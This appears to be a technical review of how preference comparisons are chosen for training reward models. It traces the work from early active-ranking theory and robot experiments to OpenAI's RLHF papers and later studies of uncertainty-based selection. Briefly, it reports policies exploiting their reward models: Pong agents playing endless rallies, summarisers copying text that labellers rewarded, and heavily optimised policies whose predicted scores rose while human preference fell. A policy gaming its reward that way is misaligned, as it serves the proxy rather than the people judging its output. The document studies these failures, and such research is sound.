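The same calculation can also help to choose which judge to ask. Liu and colleagues describe methods that give each judge a reliability β, which multiplies the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula. When two responses have equal scores, a judge with a β of 2 supplies four times as much information as one with a β of 1. When the scores differ by 4, however, the less reliable judge supplies about thirteen times as much, because the more reliable judge almost always picks the better response. That choice confirms the order but gives little information about the size of the difference. Most of these methods assume that a judge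 is equally reliable on every topic, which is doubtful when the judge compares a language assistant's answers about both medicine and poetry.

### What adaptivity can save

Ranking provides the clearest theoretical case for choosing comparisons. A thousand items form 499,500 pairs, but if every answer is correct, a sorting algorithm can rank them with about 10,000 comparisons, or 2% of the pairs. It inserts each new item by comparing it with the middle of the sorted list, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on, which takes about ten comparisons per item.

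Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, showed that far fewer comparisons are enough if the items have a known structure. They assume that each item is a point in *d*-dimensional space and that a person ranks items by their distance from her ideal point. They compare their approach to the way an optician finds the right lens among millions of prescriptions by repeatedly asking "better or worse?"

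Each comparison reveals which side of a dividing line the ideal point lies on. (In more than two dimensions, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent.) After several answers, the ideal point must lie in a small cell between the lines. The algorithm requests a comparison of a new pair only if that pair's dividing line crosses the cell. Otherwise, the earlier answers already determine the result, and the algorithm fills it in.

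As the cell shrinks, fewer lines cross it. The chance that any given comparison with the *k*th item is still undecided falls roughly as 1/*k*², and there are about *k* such comparisons. The *k*th item therefore adds about 1/*k* questions, and the total grows with the logarithm of the number of items, *n*. On average, the algorithm needs at most a constant multiple of *d* log *n* comparisons. With 1,000 items in two dimensions there are about 2<sup>37</sup> possible rankings, so even the best possible choice of questions needs about 37 answers.

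Random questions do much worse by this standard. Jamieson and Nowak show that the chance of identifying the ranking from *m* random comparisons out of *N* is roughly (*m*/*N*)<sup>*d*</sup>. In two dimensions, a 50% chance requires about 353,000 of the 499,500 comparisons. Any list of questions fixed in advance has the same problem, because earlier answers make most of the later questions redundant.

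These figures exaggerate how many comparisons the algorithm could save in training a reward model. They apply to recovering the exact order of every item, while a reward model only needs scores good enough to improve a policy, and random comparisons can produce a rough ranking much sooner. The algorithm also requires every item's position before it starts, and nobody has those positions for open-ended text.

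Noise reduces the saving further. Jamieson and Nowak have a version for judges who make persistent errors, meaning that they give the same wrong answer when asked the same question again. It needs on the order of *d* log² *n* comparisons, which is still a small number, but the ranking it finds is only probably approximately correct, whereas the comparison with random questions assumes an exact ranking.

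If errors are independent, repeating a comparison helps, but close pairs need many repetitions. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, when two responses' scores differ by 0.1, a judge prefers the better one only 52.5% of the time, and it takes about 1,000 judgments to identify it with 95% confidence. A sorting algorithm ends up comparing neighbours in the ranking, so many of its comparisons are between close pairs, where judgments are noisiest.

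*Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) reports a small practical test of this, comparing simple win counting with a method that picks comparisons using confidence bounds on each item's average win rate. The two were almost equally accurate on two datasets with budgets of 8 to 256 comparisons. The adaptive method left many pairs unresolved, and it was hard to run in parallel because each question had to wait for earlier answers. The result doesn't contradict Jamieson and Nowak's theorem, because their algorithm uses a known map of the items and this method did not.

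### From hand-coded features to video clips

Robotics researchers began choosing comparisons by uncertainty while their reward functions were still simple enough for exact statistics. In 2012, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli published a Bayesian method based on asking which of two short stretches of behaviour was better. According to Christiano and colleagues, the method assumed that the person had a target policy in mind, built from hand-coded features, and judged behaviour by how close it came to that target. The experiments used simulated judgments drawn from the same statistical model, so they could not show whether the method worked with people.

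In the same year, Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag published a paper combining active comparisons with reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues cite that paper for the idea of choosing queries by expected value of information, so the older criterion was still in use. Using it was feasible because the problems were small. The continuous ones had four degrees of freedom, and the reward was linear in hand-coded features. The judge compared whole runs of behaviour instead of short clips.

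Christian Daniel and colleagues (2014) used a Gaussian process to represent uncertainty about the reward and compared three selection rules on a robot task. All three favoured behaviour that might be better than the best so far, so the choice depended on estimated reward as well as uncertainty. Upper confidence bound, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to the estimated reward, produced the best final behaviour but required the most questions. Choosing by the probability of improvement required the fewest questions and produced slightly worse final behaviour.

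Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues (2017) used a simulator to construct new pairs of trajectories for the judge, rather than relying only on behaviour a robot had already produced. Their rule, volume removal, picks the question whose less helpful answer would eliminate the largest share of the possible reward functions. This resembles the cautious rule that stalled in Wang and Boutilier's experiments. Volume removal can also give the best possible score to a question that doesn't help distinguish the models. On the tied pair from the ensemble example, either answer halves the weight of all three models. This earns the top score because it removes half the volume, but the models remain exactly as plausible relative to one another as before.

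Erdem Bıyık and colleagues pointed out this problem in 2019. They argued that volume removal had worked in practice because the optimiser usually stopped at a more useful question. Choosing questions by mutual information took no more computation, avoided the flaw and produced questions that people found easier to answer.

### Three predictors and ten times as many candidates

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues extended this work to neural networks. Their tasks had dozens of degrees of freedom or used raw images from video games, so they could not compute an exact probability distribution over reward functions and used an ensemble of three reward predictors instead. Each predictor learned from its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, and the policy trained on the average of their normalised scores.

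While the policy acted and learned from the predicted reward, the program sent a person pairs of clips from the policy's recent behaviour, and the predictors learned from the person's answers. To choose the pairs, the program sampled ten times as many as it would show. Each predictor forecast which clip the person would prefer, and the program showed the pairs whose forecasts had the highest variance. The answers therefore influenced both the policy that produced the clips and the choice of pairs.

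The researchers collected labels more often at the beginning, when the predictors had the least training. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed behaviour from an untrained policy. The labelling rate then fell, reaching half its initial level after two million timesteps. On Atari, the first 500 comparisons showed behaviour from an untrained policy, and the researchers trained the predictors on only the latest 3,000 labels so that old behaviour would not dominate.

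With 700 human comparisons per task, the method came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robot tasks. People took three to five seconds per answer. Depending on the task, their labels were between half as useful and fully as useful as error-free simulated labels, except on a four-legged robot task, where the human labels were more useful. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no reward function, with 900 comparisons in under an hour.

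With 5,500 human comparisons per game, agents improved on most of the seven Atari games tested but never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On several games, agents trained on human labels did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer simulated labels. One possible reason is that contractors worked at uneven rates, so their labels were concentrated on whatever the policy was doing at the time.

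The method used about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group had, but less than ten times as much human time, because the clips were short.

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. They used 700 simulated labels per run on the robot tasks and about 5,500 on Atari, and averaged the results over five and three runs respectively. One version, which kept the three predictors but picked pairs at random, did better than the full method on some tasks. The researchers called their selection rule "a crude approximation" and wrote that pairs should ideally be chosen by the expected value of information, which they left for future work.

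The paper does not explain why selection sometimes hurt, but the method's design suggests some reasons. Three predictors give a rough estimate of uncertainty, so choosing the tenth of pairs with the highest estimates tends to favour pairs whose uncertainty was overestimated. The program also scored each pair separately, so the pairs it showed could provide overlapping information. And the predictors may have disagreed most about odd behaviour that the policy would have abandoned anyway. The simulated judge always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so human error was not a cause.

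A second version used a single predictor and also chose pairs at random, because measuring disagreement requires more than one predictor. It therefore differs from the full method in two ways. The fair comparison is with the version that used three predictors and random pairs, which differs only in the number of predictors.

Collecting every query at the start of training worked much worse than collecting queries throughout. Because of distribution shift, the reward predictors captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so they played very long rallies that repeated the same moves. The researchers concluded that human feedback needs to arrive during reinforcement learning. Of the two kinds of adaptivity they tested, only asking about the policy's current behaviour reliably mattered. Choosing the most uncertain pair was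 optional. They also estimated that the labels already cost about as much as the computing.

### Later tests on robots and games

In 2018, some of the same researchers returned to Atari in work led by Borja Ibarz and picked pairs at random. But in simulated robot experiments by Kimin Lee and colleagues in 2021, selection by uncertainty often beat random choice. Their criteria included average entropy, which does very badly on the tied pair, so a rule with a clear theoretical flaw can still help in practice.

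*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested selecting pairs by uncertainty on a simulated running robot with two competing objectives. Two simulated judges with different priorities each answered 300 questions. One version drew pairs at random from behaviour the robot had produced while exploring before training. The other scored ten times as many candidate pairs by the reward model's uncertainty and asked about the most uncertain ones. Over five runs, selection was consistently but only slightly ahead.

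Clip length mattered more. With the same 300 questions per judge, clips of 50 timesteps led to slower early progress than clips of 35 timesteps or a single timestep, but to better final behaviour. Christiano and colleagues had also found longer clips more useful per question, though less useful per frame. Adikari and colleagues kept random selection as their default because it doesn't require estimating uncertainty or scoring extra candidates.

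Shin and colleagues separated the effect of selecting pairs from the effect of a changing policy by using fixed recordings of robot behaviour. Earlier answers could affect which pair the judge saw next, but not the behaviour in the recordings.

They first had to discard many standard tasks because a better reward model could make little difference on them. On one recording of a hopping robot, a policy trained with the true reward scored 1,152, and one trained with a constant reward for every action scored 1,193. The researchers kept five tasks on which an uninformative reward clearly hurt performance, and used simulated judges that made no errors. The table compares random pairs with pairs on which an ensemble of seven models disagreed. A policy score of 100 matches training on the true reward. Accuracy is measured after ten rounds of questions, on comparisons the reward model had not seen.

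| Task | Policy score, random | Policy score, disagreement | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 86.7% | 91.6% |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 68.6% | 78.3% |
| Running robot | 96.1 | 113.7 | 87.3% | 94.2% |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 84.1% | 88.1% |
| Robot kitchen | 79.6 | 105.0 | 97.8% | 98.6% |

Selection made the reward model more accurate on all five tasks. It improved the policy on four of them, although the researchers claim in their conclusion that it improved all five. On the traffic task, the policy got worse. The researchers also estimated uncertainty by dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network and measures how much its predictions vary. In the medium maze, choosing comparisons this way raised the reward model's accuracy from 68.6% to 79.5%, but the policy score fell from 71.6 to 52.6. The snorkelling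 problem may explain both results.

The gains are uncertain because each score is an average of only three runs. When the researchers gave less weight to extreme runs, the advantage of disagreement in the medium maze shrank from 14.8 points to 0.8. In the small maze, changing the algorithm that trained the policy reversed the result: disagreement beat random choice by 93.5 to 78.2 with one algorithm and lost by 54.8 to 87.0 with another.

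The benefit of selection also depended on how many random comparisons came first. On the running robot, it was largest after 50 and smaller after 25 or 100. Shin and colleagues suggest that 25 were too few to train an ensemble whose disagreements were informative, while 100 were enough to train a good reward model without selection.

Shin and colleagues also tested the methods with six people, who judged clips from the medium maze. They could not retrain the ensemble fast enough between answers to choose questions live, so each participant labelled 100 random pairs, and each method then picked 15 of those labels to learn from. On average, the policies scored 119.8 with random choice and 117.3 with disagreement, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. Random choice was ahead for four of the six participants, and for one of the others the difference was only 0.01. The researchers attribute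 this to the small pool, because 100 pairs leave little room for choice. With all 600 labels in one pool, the scores were 122.5 for random choice and 122.6 for disagreement.

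## From a live labelling loop to large batches, 2019 to 2022

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues collected judgments while the policy trained and selected pairs by disagreement. OpenAI researchers, including Christiano, applied the method to language models in three papers between 2019 and 2022. In the first, they kept collecting judgments during training but stopped selecting pairs by disagreement, and in the second they stopped collecting judgments during training as well.

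### Four responses per query

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks. In the two style tasks, the model continued a book excerpt by 24 tokens, and labellers rewarded either positive, happy text or vivid physical description. In the other two, the model summarised either news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail or Reddit posts whose writers had added their own summaries, from a dataset called TL;DR ("too long; didn't read").

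Each query showed one text and four responses, and the labeller picked the best. Reading an article takes time, and the researchers wanted more than a single pair judged for that effort. A choice among four can also carry two bits of information instead of one. To learn from these choices, the reward model used a version of the Bradley–Terry formula with four terms:

$$P(b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x, y_i)}}$$

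Here *x* is the text, *y<sub>i</sub>* are the responses and *b* is the labeller's choice. If the four responses score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the model gives the first a 53% chance of being chosen.

The researchers had first tried ratings from 1 to 10. Good labellers used the scale in different ways, and when most scores were 7s and 8s, a labeller could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. The ratings also drifted during training because labellers adjusted to the changing policy's output.

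All four responses were ordinary samples from a single policy. The program did not score candidate queries or measure uncertainty, so it had already dropped the selection step used in 2017. As a result, many queries offered similar responses. When the researchers chose among four responses in the sentiment and Reddit summary tasks, they agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

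### Ordering labels while the policy trained

The labels came from Scale AI, a data-labelling company whose software accepted queries automatically and returned the choices. The policy trained for two million episodes, each consisting of one response and its score. Before episode *n*, the program needed at least this many labels:

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{2{,}000{,}000}\right)^2\right)$$

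*N*<sub>0</sub> is the number of labels collected before training and *N* is the final total. The schedule required more labels early on, with 44% of those left to collect after the first *N*<sub>0</sub> due a quarter of the way through training and 75% due by halfway. Training paused if too few had arrived. To keep the labellers busy, the program kept at least 1,000 queries waiting, so they could be judging a slightly older version of the policy than the one being trained on their answers.

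The program trained the reward model once before the policy started, then retrained it 19 times, each after the same number of new labels. Each retraining started from the original language model and made one pass through every label collected so far. In a run with 60,000 labels, at most about 3,200 new ones arrived between retrainings.

For the offline version, the researchers set *N*<sub>0</sub> equal to *N*, so all the labels were for responses from the original model. They trained the reward model only once.

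### What the live loop gained

To compare two trained models, the researchers took 1,024 texts, had both models respond, and counted which model a majority of three labellers preferred.

| Task | Labels per model | Online model preferred | Offline model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive continuations | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| TL;DR summaries | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
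| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

Collecting labels live made no difference on the style tasks. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that these tasks may need very little data, and offline models trained on 5,000 labels did perform about as well as those trained on 20,000.

For summaries, the online model won on both datasets, but the size of its advantage is less certain. The paper's introduction gives the TL;DR figure as 71%, while its table of results gives 64%. With 1,024 texts, sampling error is only about three percentage points either way, but this excludes variation between training runs. The researchers warned that this variation was considerable and that repeating runs with human labellers was expensive. On CNN/Daily Mail, the online model also led by three points on ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference summary, but they wrote that this gap might be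 largely noise.

Another of their results shows how large the noise could be. On TL;DR, the online model trained on 60,000 labels lost 40% to 60% against the one trained on 30,000. Doubling the number of labels should not make a model worse, yet this gap is not much smaller than the one between the online and offline models. Still, both summarization datasets favoured live collection, as did the robot and Atari experiments of 2017, which makes the case for it stronger than a single result would.

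The way the labellers judged summaries also complicates the result. The online model had learned to copy, taking 71% of its summary sentences straight from the Reddit post on TL;DR and 98% from the article on CNN/Daily Mail. Labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but they liked the first three sentences of the text even better. Their instructions were to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying, and a quick way to confirm that a sentence is accurate is to see whether it was copied. Since labellers from the same company both trained and judged the models, some of the online model's advantage may come from having better learned what these labellers favoured. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because the researchers thought the offline model often wrote inaccurate summaries.

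### Three complaints and a plan

Despite these results, Ziegler and colleagues decided to stop collecting labels live. Their first complaint was that labelling, reward-model training and policy training all ran together in one distributed system. This was much more complicated to build than three separate programs, and a bug in any part stopped everything.

Failed experiments were also hard to diagnose, because the researchers couldn't change one part while keeping the others fixed. They often had to switch to offline training to debug a problem, then switch back.

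Their third complaint was that they found bad labels too late. Scale mixed benchmark questions into the freelancers' work, using answers that several trusted labellers had agreed on. The responses in these questions came from the original model, and the policy's responses stopped resembling them as it changed, so a worker could in principle tell a test from a real query. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have been trained on some of that worker's labels. The researchers often discovered drops in quality only after a run had finished, and they blamed live collection for their failure to notice that labellers were rewarding copies.

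The comparison between online and offline models did not measure this cost. The researchers had expected live collection to be crucial, so they asked Scale for the same fast turnaround in the offline experiments. The offline models therefore lost the benefit of fresh responses without gaining the more careful checking that a slower schedule allows.

As a compromise, the researchers proposed collecting labels in repeated batches and keeping the reward model fixed while the policy trains. This allows much more time for labelling than live queries do, and each part of the system can be tested separately. They cited work on dialogue by Jiwei Li and colleagues (2016), who had found in simulation that online and batched training performed similarly.

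They also expected selection to return. The labels are used only to train the reward model, which is ordinary supervised learning, so any batch active learning method could choose which of the policy's outputs to label. The paper mentions several, including some based on entropy and some that look for examples unlike those already labelled.

### Reddit summaries in large batches

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, adopted the batches but not the active learning. They worked on TL;DR with larger models, of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and alternated between sending labellers a large batch of summary pairs and retraining on all the labels so far. They called this the offline setting, but later batches contained summaries from policies trained using earlier labels, so the process was a loose form of iterated batches.

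The paper's four successive reward models were trained on about 10,800, 41,900, 47,100 and 64,700 comparisons. The second had about 31,000 more labels than the first, whereas the live system of 2019 retrained after every few thousand.

The researchers started with about three million Reddit posts. They removed duplicates, posts of more than 512 tokens, posts on topics such as graphic sex or suicide, and posts from forums that the general public would find hard to follow. They also kept only posts whose original summary had 24 to 48 tokens, to limit the effect of length on people's judgments. These filters, none of which depended on the labellers' answers, left 123,169 posts, more than half of them from a single forum about relationships.

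For each comparison, a labeller read two summaries of a post and marked on a nine-point scale which was better and how confident they were. Before seeing the post, they wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which helped expose ambiguous wording. Most pairs went to only one labeller. A majority vote of three labellers would have raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the researchers preferred to collect more comparisons.

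Adding up the label counts in the paper gives the following mixture of summary sources for the final reward model.

| Summaries in the pair | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One by the Reddit user, one by a supervised model | 21,484 | 33% |
| Both by supervised models | 19,166 | 30% |
| At least one by a policy trained with reinforcement learning | 14,680 | 23% |
| At least one "best of *N*", and none by such a policy | 9,379 | 14% |

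To produce a "best of *N*" summary, the researchers sampled between 8 and 512 summaries from a supervised model (one trained only on the Reddit users' summaries) and kept the one the current reward model scored highest. The bottom two rows therefore contain the pairs that earlier labels had influenced, and they make up 37% of the dataset.

Stiennon and colleagues had no systematic plan for this mixture and "chose what seemed best at the time". But most batches included some pairs of a human summary and a supervised model's summary. Because these sources stayed the same from batch to batch, the researchers could use the pairs to check whether labellers' standards were changing.

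Trained policies contributed to a growing share of the labels over the project, including 69% of those added between the third reward model and the final one. The researchers had shown why such labels might be needed when they trained policies harder and harder against the third reward model. People liked the summaries more at first, then less, while the predicted preference kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were inversely related to people's preferences. How much the new labels helped is unclear, because the researchers also improved the training settings and cleaned the data between versions.

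Labels on a trained policy's summaries were also the noisiest. Even the researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same policy trained with reinforcement learning, compared with about 80% when one was written by a human and the other by a supervised model. The easier comparisons gave more reliable labels, but they covered text that the trained policy would no longer write.

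People preferred the final 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Labellers also agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, 77% against 73% on a shared set of pairs. Batches helped, because they gave the researchers time to send labellers feedback and dismiss the least accurate. But the researchers had also written more detailed instructions, opened a chat room for questions, used larger models and started from a policy that had already learned to summarise, so the improvement over 2019 doesn't show whether batches work better than live collection.

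### Ranking several responses at once

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) created InstructGPT by applying the method to GPT-3 and to almost any request a customer might type. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time.

The reward model's training set had 33,207 prompts. Contractors wrote 6,623 of them, and the other 26,584 came from customers who had tried earlier InstructGPT models on a public test page. Contractors had to write prompts at the start because customers seldom sent plain instructions to a model that could not follow them. An earlier model therefore influenced what customers wrote, although it had learned from written demonstrations rather than comparisons.

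The researchers removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, limited each customer to about 200 prompts, and filtered out personal information. Labellers could skip a request if they couldn't tell what the customer wanted. The data also depended on who the customers were. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. More than 96% of the data was in English.

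Ouyang and colleagues took most of the responses from the earlier supervised models and some from policies trained with reinforcement learning, though they note that developers can repeat the cycle with the best current policy.

They mainly changed the size of the query. Each labeller saw between four and nine responses to a prompt and ranked them all. A ranking of *K* responses gives *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 and nine give 36. Across the training set, this makes between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus the ties, which the researchers dropped. Counting pairs overstates how informative the dataset was, because if a labeller puts *A* above *B* and *B* above *C*, the result for *A* and *C* adds nothing. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so a full ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 independent answers could carry. One misjudged response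 can also affect all eight pairs that include it.

This overlap caused trouble in training. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model met the same response up to eight times in one pass through the data and began to memorise instead of generalising. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, with the loss

$$\mathrm{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

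where *y<sub>w</sub>* is the response with the higher rank, *y<sub>l</sub>* is the one with the lower rank, and σ turns the difference in scores into the Bradley–Terry probability. The fraction in front stops a prompt with 36 pairs from counting six times as much as a prompt with 6. The model also has to score each response only once, however many pairs it belongs to, which saves a good deal of computing.

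Active learners choose which pairs of responses to ask about, but that choice is unnecessary when a labeller ranks every response shown. Someone still has to choose which prompts and responses to show, and neither Stiennon and colleagues nor Ouyang and colleagues describe using the reward model's uncertainty to do so.

### What was random in these datasets

Later researchers often describe the practice of this period more simply than the original papers do. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), which argues for choosing prompts actively, describes the papers of 2020 and 2022 as picking prompts uniformly at random from a pool and then sampling a pair of responses from the supervised model. This description fairly reflects the lack of active prompt selection in those papers, but it oversimplifies the procedures they used.

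| Choice | Ziegler and colleagues, online version | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Random excerpts, articles or posts | Reddit posts that passed several filters | Filtered customer requests, plus prompts by contractors |
| Source of responses | Current policy | Human writers and many models, mixed by hand | Mostly supervised models, some trained policies |
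| Responses shown | Four samples | Two, sometimes the best of up to 512 | Four to nine, all ranked |
| Time | Throughout policy training | Large batches between training runs | Between training runs |
| Use of uncertainty | None | None | None |

The wording of each response was random in all three, because a language model generates text by sampling one token after another. But the researchers sometimes restricted what labellers saw. In 2019, they showed them only continuations with a full stop between the 16th and 24th tokens, and cut each one off at that full stop so that it would read more naturally.

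The pools of prompts were far from representative of what people might ask, and sampling at random from a pool reproduces its gaps. For example, when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it accepted false premises because few of its training prompts contained any. They suggested that in later work labellers could search for the model's worst behaviour and add it to the data, which would mean people were selecting prompts adaptively.

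Some responses were also selected using "best of *N*", in which the reward model picks what labellers see, so labellers' earlier answers determine which of several hundred summaries appears in the next question. The model picks the summary with the highest score rather than the one whose score is most uncertain. This can reveal responses that the model overrates, but it does little to reveal those it underrates, because labellers seldom see them.

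### Two changes with different reasons

Switching from live collection to batches is a separate decision from giving up adaptive selection of questions. Ziegler and colleagues dropped adaptive selection while they were still collecting labels in a live loop. They recommended batches selected by uncertainty, but neither of the later papers adopted that combination.

The documented reasons for using batches concern engineering and the supervision of labellers, and none of them is a reason to stop selecting which comparisons to label. Selection should even be easier on a slower schedule, since a program has days instead of seconds to choose the next batch.

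None of the three papers explains why selection disappeared. Random pairs sometimes did better than selected ones in the 2017 experiments, so the researchers had little reason to insist on selection. The extra training may also have mattered. With three reward models, as in 2017, the live system of 2019 would have needed 60 training runs instead of 20, each starting from a language model with 774 million parameters. Scoring extra candidates is a less convincing explanation, at least for 2020, when Stiennon and colleagues were already scoring up to 512 summaries of a single post to find the best one.

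## Whether random comparisons were good enough

Collecting comparisons at random is wasteful only if choosing them would have given a better reward model for the same money and time. The case for choosing them depends on five premises:

1. Labels are the main cost.
2. Some comparisons are much more informative than others.
3. A reward model can identify the informative ones before anyone labels them.
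4. Selecting comparisons costs less than it saves, including the cost of waiting for answers.
5. Selected comparisons stay useful for training later models.

OpenAI's papers of 2019 to 2022 don't work through this argument, and much of the evidence on it appeared later.

### What the labels cost

Labels were cheap in 2017. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a day of training on an Atari game cost about $25 in rented computing. The 5,000 or so labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. A selection rule that halved the number of labels would have saved $18 per game. The researchers concluded that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns.

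Text takes much longer to judge than a two-second video clip. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, assume five minutes per comparison of two summaries, so 100,000 comparisons would take one person more than four years of full-time work. At the same minimum wage, that work would cost about $60,000, or 60 cents per comparison, compared with less than one cent for the video clips.

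Professional data costs more. Lambert gives about $500,000 as an example of a fairly small contract with a data vendor, and says serious collection can cost millions. Labels for language models are therefore expensive enough that reducing the number needed is worthwhile.

Selection could save only part of that money, however. In the first weeks of a contract, the buyer and the vendor are still working out what they want and how to get it, and Lambert expects buyers to discard a larger share of these early batches than of later ones for poor quality. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert goes further, saying that much of the first batches gets thrown out. Teams hope to see their model improve by the fourth or fifth week. An inexperienced team may reach the last week without a clear gain and still have to collect comparisons of responses from models it doesn't trust.

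More informative questions would not shorten this period of adjustment. They might not reduce the bill either, because a team that has committed to six weeks of deliveries presumably pays for all of them. The benefit would have to be a better reward model. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of preference data probably never contributes to a final model, but he attributes the waste to poor quality and unprepared teams, and doesn't mention uninformative questions.

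### One exceptional prompt in ten thousand

Comparisons differ in how informative they are, as the Fisher information of different pairs shows. Less obviously, a large random sample can miss something important, as it does in a case Das and colleagues constructed.

Suppose there are 10,000 prompts with two responses each, and a response's score depends on two features. On 9,999 ordinary prompts, the better response has one more unit of the first feature and the same amount of the second. On one exceptional prompt, the better response has half a unit less of the first feature and 0.87 units more of the second. The true weights are 9.2 for the first feature and 16 for the second, so the better response scores about 9.2 points higher on every prompt.

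A developer who labels 500 random prompts has a 95% chance of missing the exceptional one. Judges almost never make a mistake when the gap is this large, so there is also a 95% chance that all 500 labels favour the better response. From these labels, the developer can learn that the first feature is good but nothing about the second. The fitting procedure, which limits the overall size of the weights, then gives all the weight to the first feature.

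| Prompts | Difference in features | True lead of the better response | Estimated lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,999 ordinary | 1, 0 | 9.2 | 18.4 |
| 1 exceptional | −0.5, 0.87 | 9.2 | −9.2 |

The reward model therefore prefers the wrong response on the exceptional prompt. With *N* prompts and *T* labels, the probability of this failure is at least

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^{2T} \ge 1 - \frac{2T}{N}$$

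which is about 90% here. More labels on ordinary prompts do nothing to reduce the loss on the exceptional one, and this is what Das and colleagues mean by a constant gap. Their own algorithm asks about the prompt and the pair whose score difference is least certain given the earlier questions. It would reach the exceptional prompt by its second question.

The construction requires far fewer labels than prompts, which may not hold for a real dataset. Das and colleagues acknowledge that with more labels than prompts, a developer could label every prompt. Stiennon and colleagues had about 64,700 comparisons for 123,169 Reddit posts, and at that ratio the calculation above gives a 35% chance of failure instead of 90%.

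The result also concerns the loss on the worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the loss is less than 0.001 points. The worst case matters if that prompt is about the dose of a medicine, but most improvements to an assistant depend on how it performs across many requests.

The least realistic assumption seems to be that only one prompt reveals the second feature. Real prompts come in types, and a language model can apply what it learns from one prompt to others like it. If 1% of prompts depended on the second feature, the chance that 500 random labels would miss all of them would be less than 1%. If 0.1% did, the chance would be 61%. A larger sample largely removes the problem, because a type that makes up 0.1% of prompts would appear about 33 times in a random sample the size of InstructGPT's 33,207 prompts.

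Some types of prompt are rarer than that in the available data, as questions with false premises may have been in InstructGPT's training data. This resembles the constructed case. An algorithm that selects from a pool can find the few such questions in it, but if there are none, someone has to write them.

The theory also favors adaptive selection less strongly than it first appears to. Das and colleagues prove an upper bound on their algorithm's loss that shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so quadrupling the labels halves the bound. But the bound includes a factor that grows as judgments become more predictable, and judgments in the constructed case are almost perfectly predictable. With 500 labels, the bound is too loose to be useful in that case, even though the algorithm would do well.

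Selected comparisons worked better than random ones in two experiments. In the first, GPT-2 learned to write positive film reviews, with preferences supplied by a sentiment classifier. A reward model trained on 250 selected pairs was more accurate than one trained on 2,000 random pairs. The second experiment used Anthropic's dialogue data and treated an existing reward model's scores as the true reward. According to that reward model, the policy trained with selected comparisons beat the one trained with random comparisons 60% of the time.

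The researchers had prepared the second pool in a way that favoured selection. Pairs with nearly equal scores made up about 43% of the dialogue data they sorted, but they raised this to 56% in the training pool. They explained that random choice was more likely to hurt when such pairs were common. The experiment shows that selection helps when many comparisons are close to ties, but it is weaker evidence that selection helps with ordinary data.

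The version of the algorithm in these experiments also does not use earlier answers to choose new questions. It measures uncertainty from the features of the responses and the pairs it has already chosen. Since the features come from a fixed model, the researchers could have drawn up the whole list of questions before collecting any labels.

### What an ensemble can tell about its own errors

Gleave and Irving obtained a much less encouraging result for a language reward model with real human labels. They used comparisons of Reddit summaries collected by Stiennon and colleagues, 92,858 for training and 50,719 for testing. Their reward models started from a 417-million-parameter version of Gopher, a DeepMind language model.

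The human answers already existed, but the program saw an answer only after choosing that comparison. For each of 4,096 labels, it drew 16 comparisons at random and picked the one that looked most informative. The researchers tried three rules:

- Uncertainty sampling picked the comparison for which the predicted preference was closest to 50%.
- Thompson sampling picked one member of an ensemble at random, then chose the comparison to which that member gave the highest reward.
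- The variance rule picked the comparison on which the members' predictions differed most, much like the rule of 2017.

None of the three did significantly better than random choice over five runs. The result was the same with 1,024 labels, and in tests of the reward models on news summaries instead of Reddit posts.

Uncertainty sampling failed because it favours near ties, as predictive entropy does. The variance rule should avoid near ties, but it did not help either. To find out why, the researchers needed to know how wrong each prediction was, which a single human label can't show.

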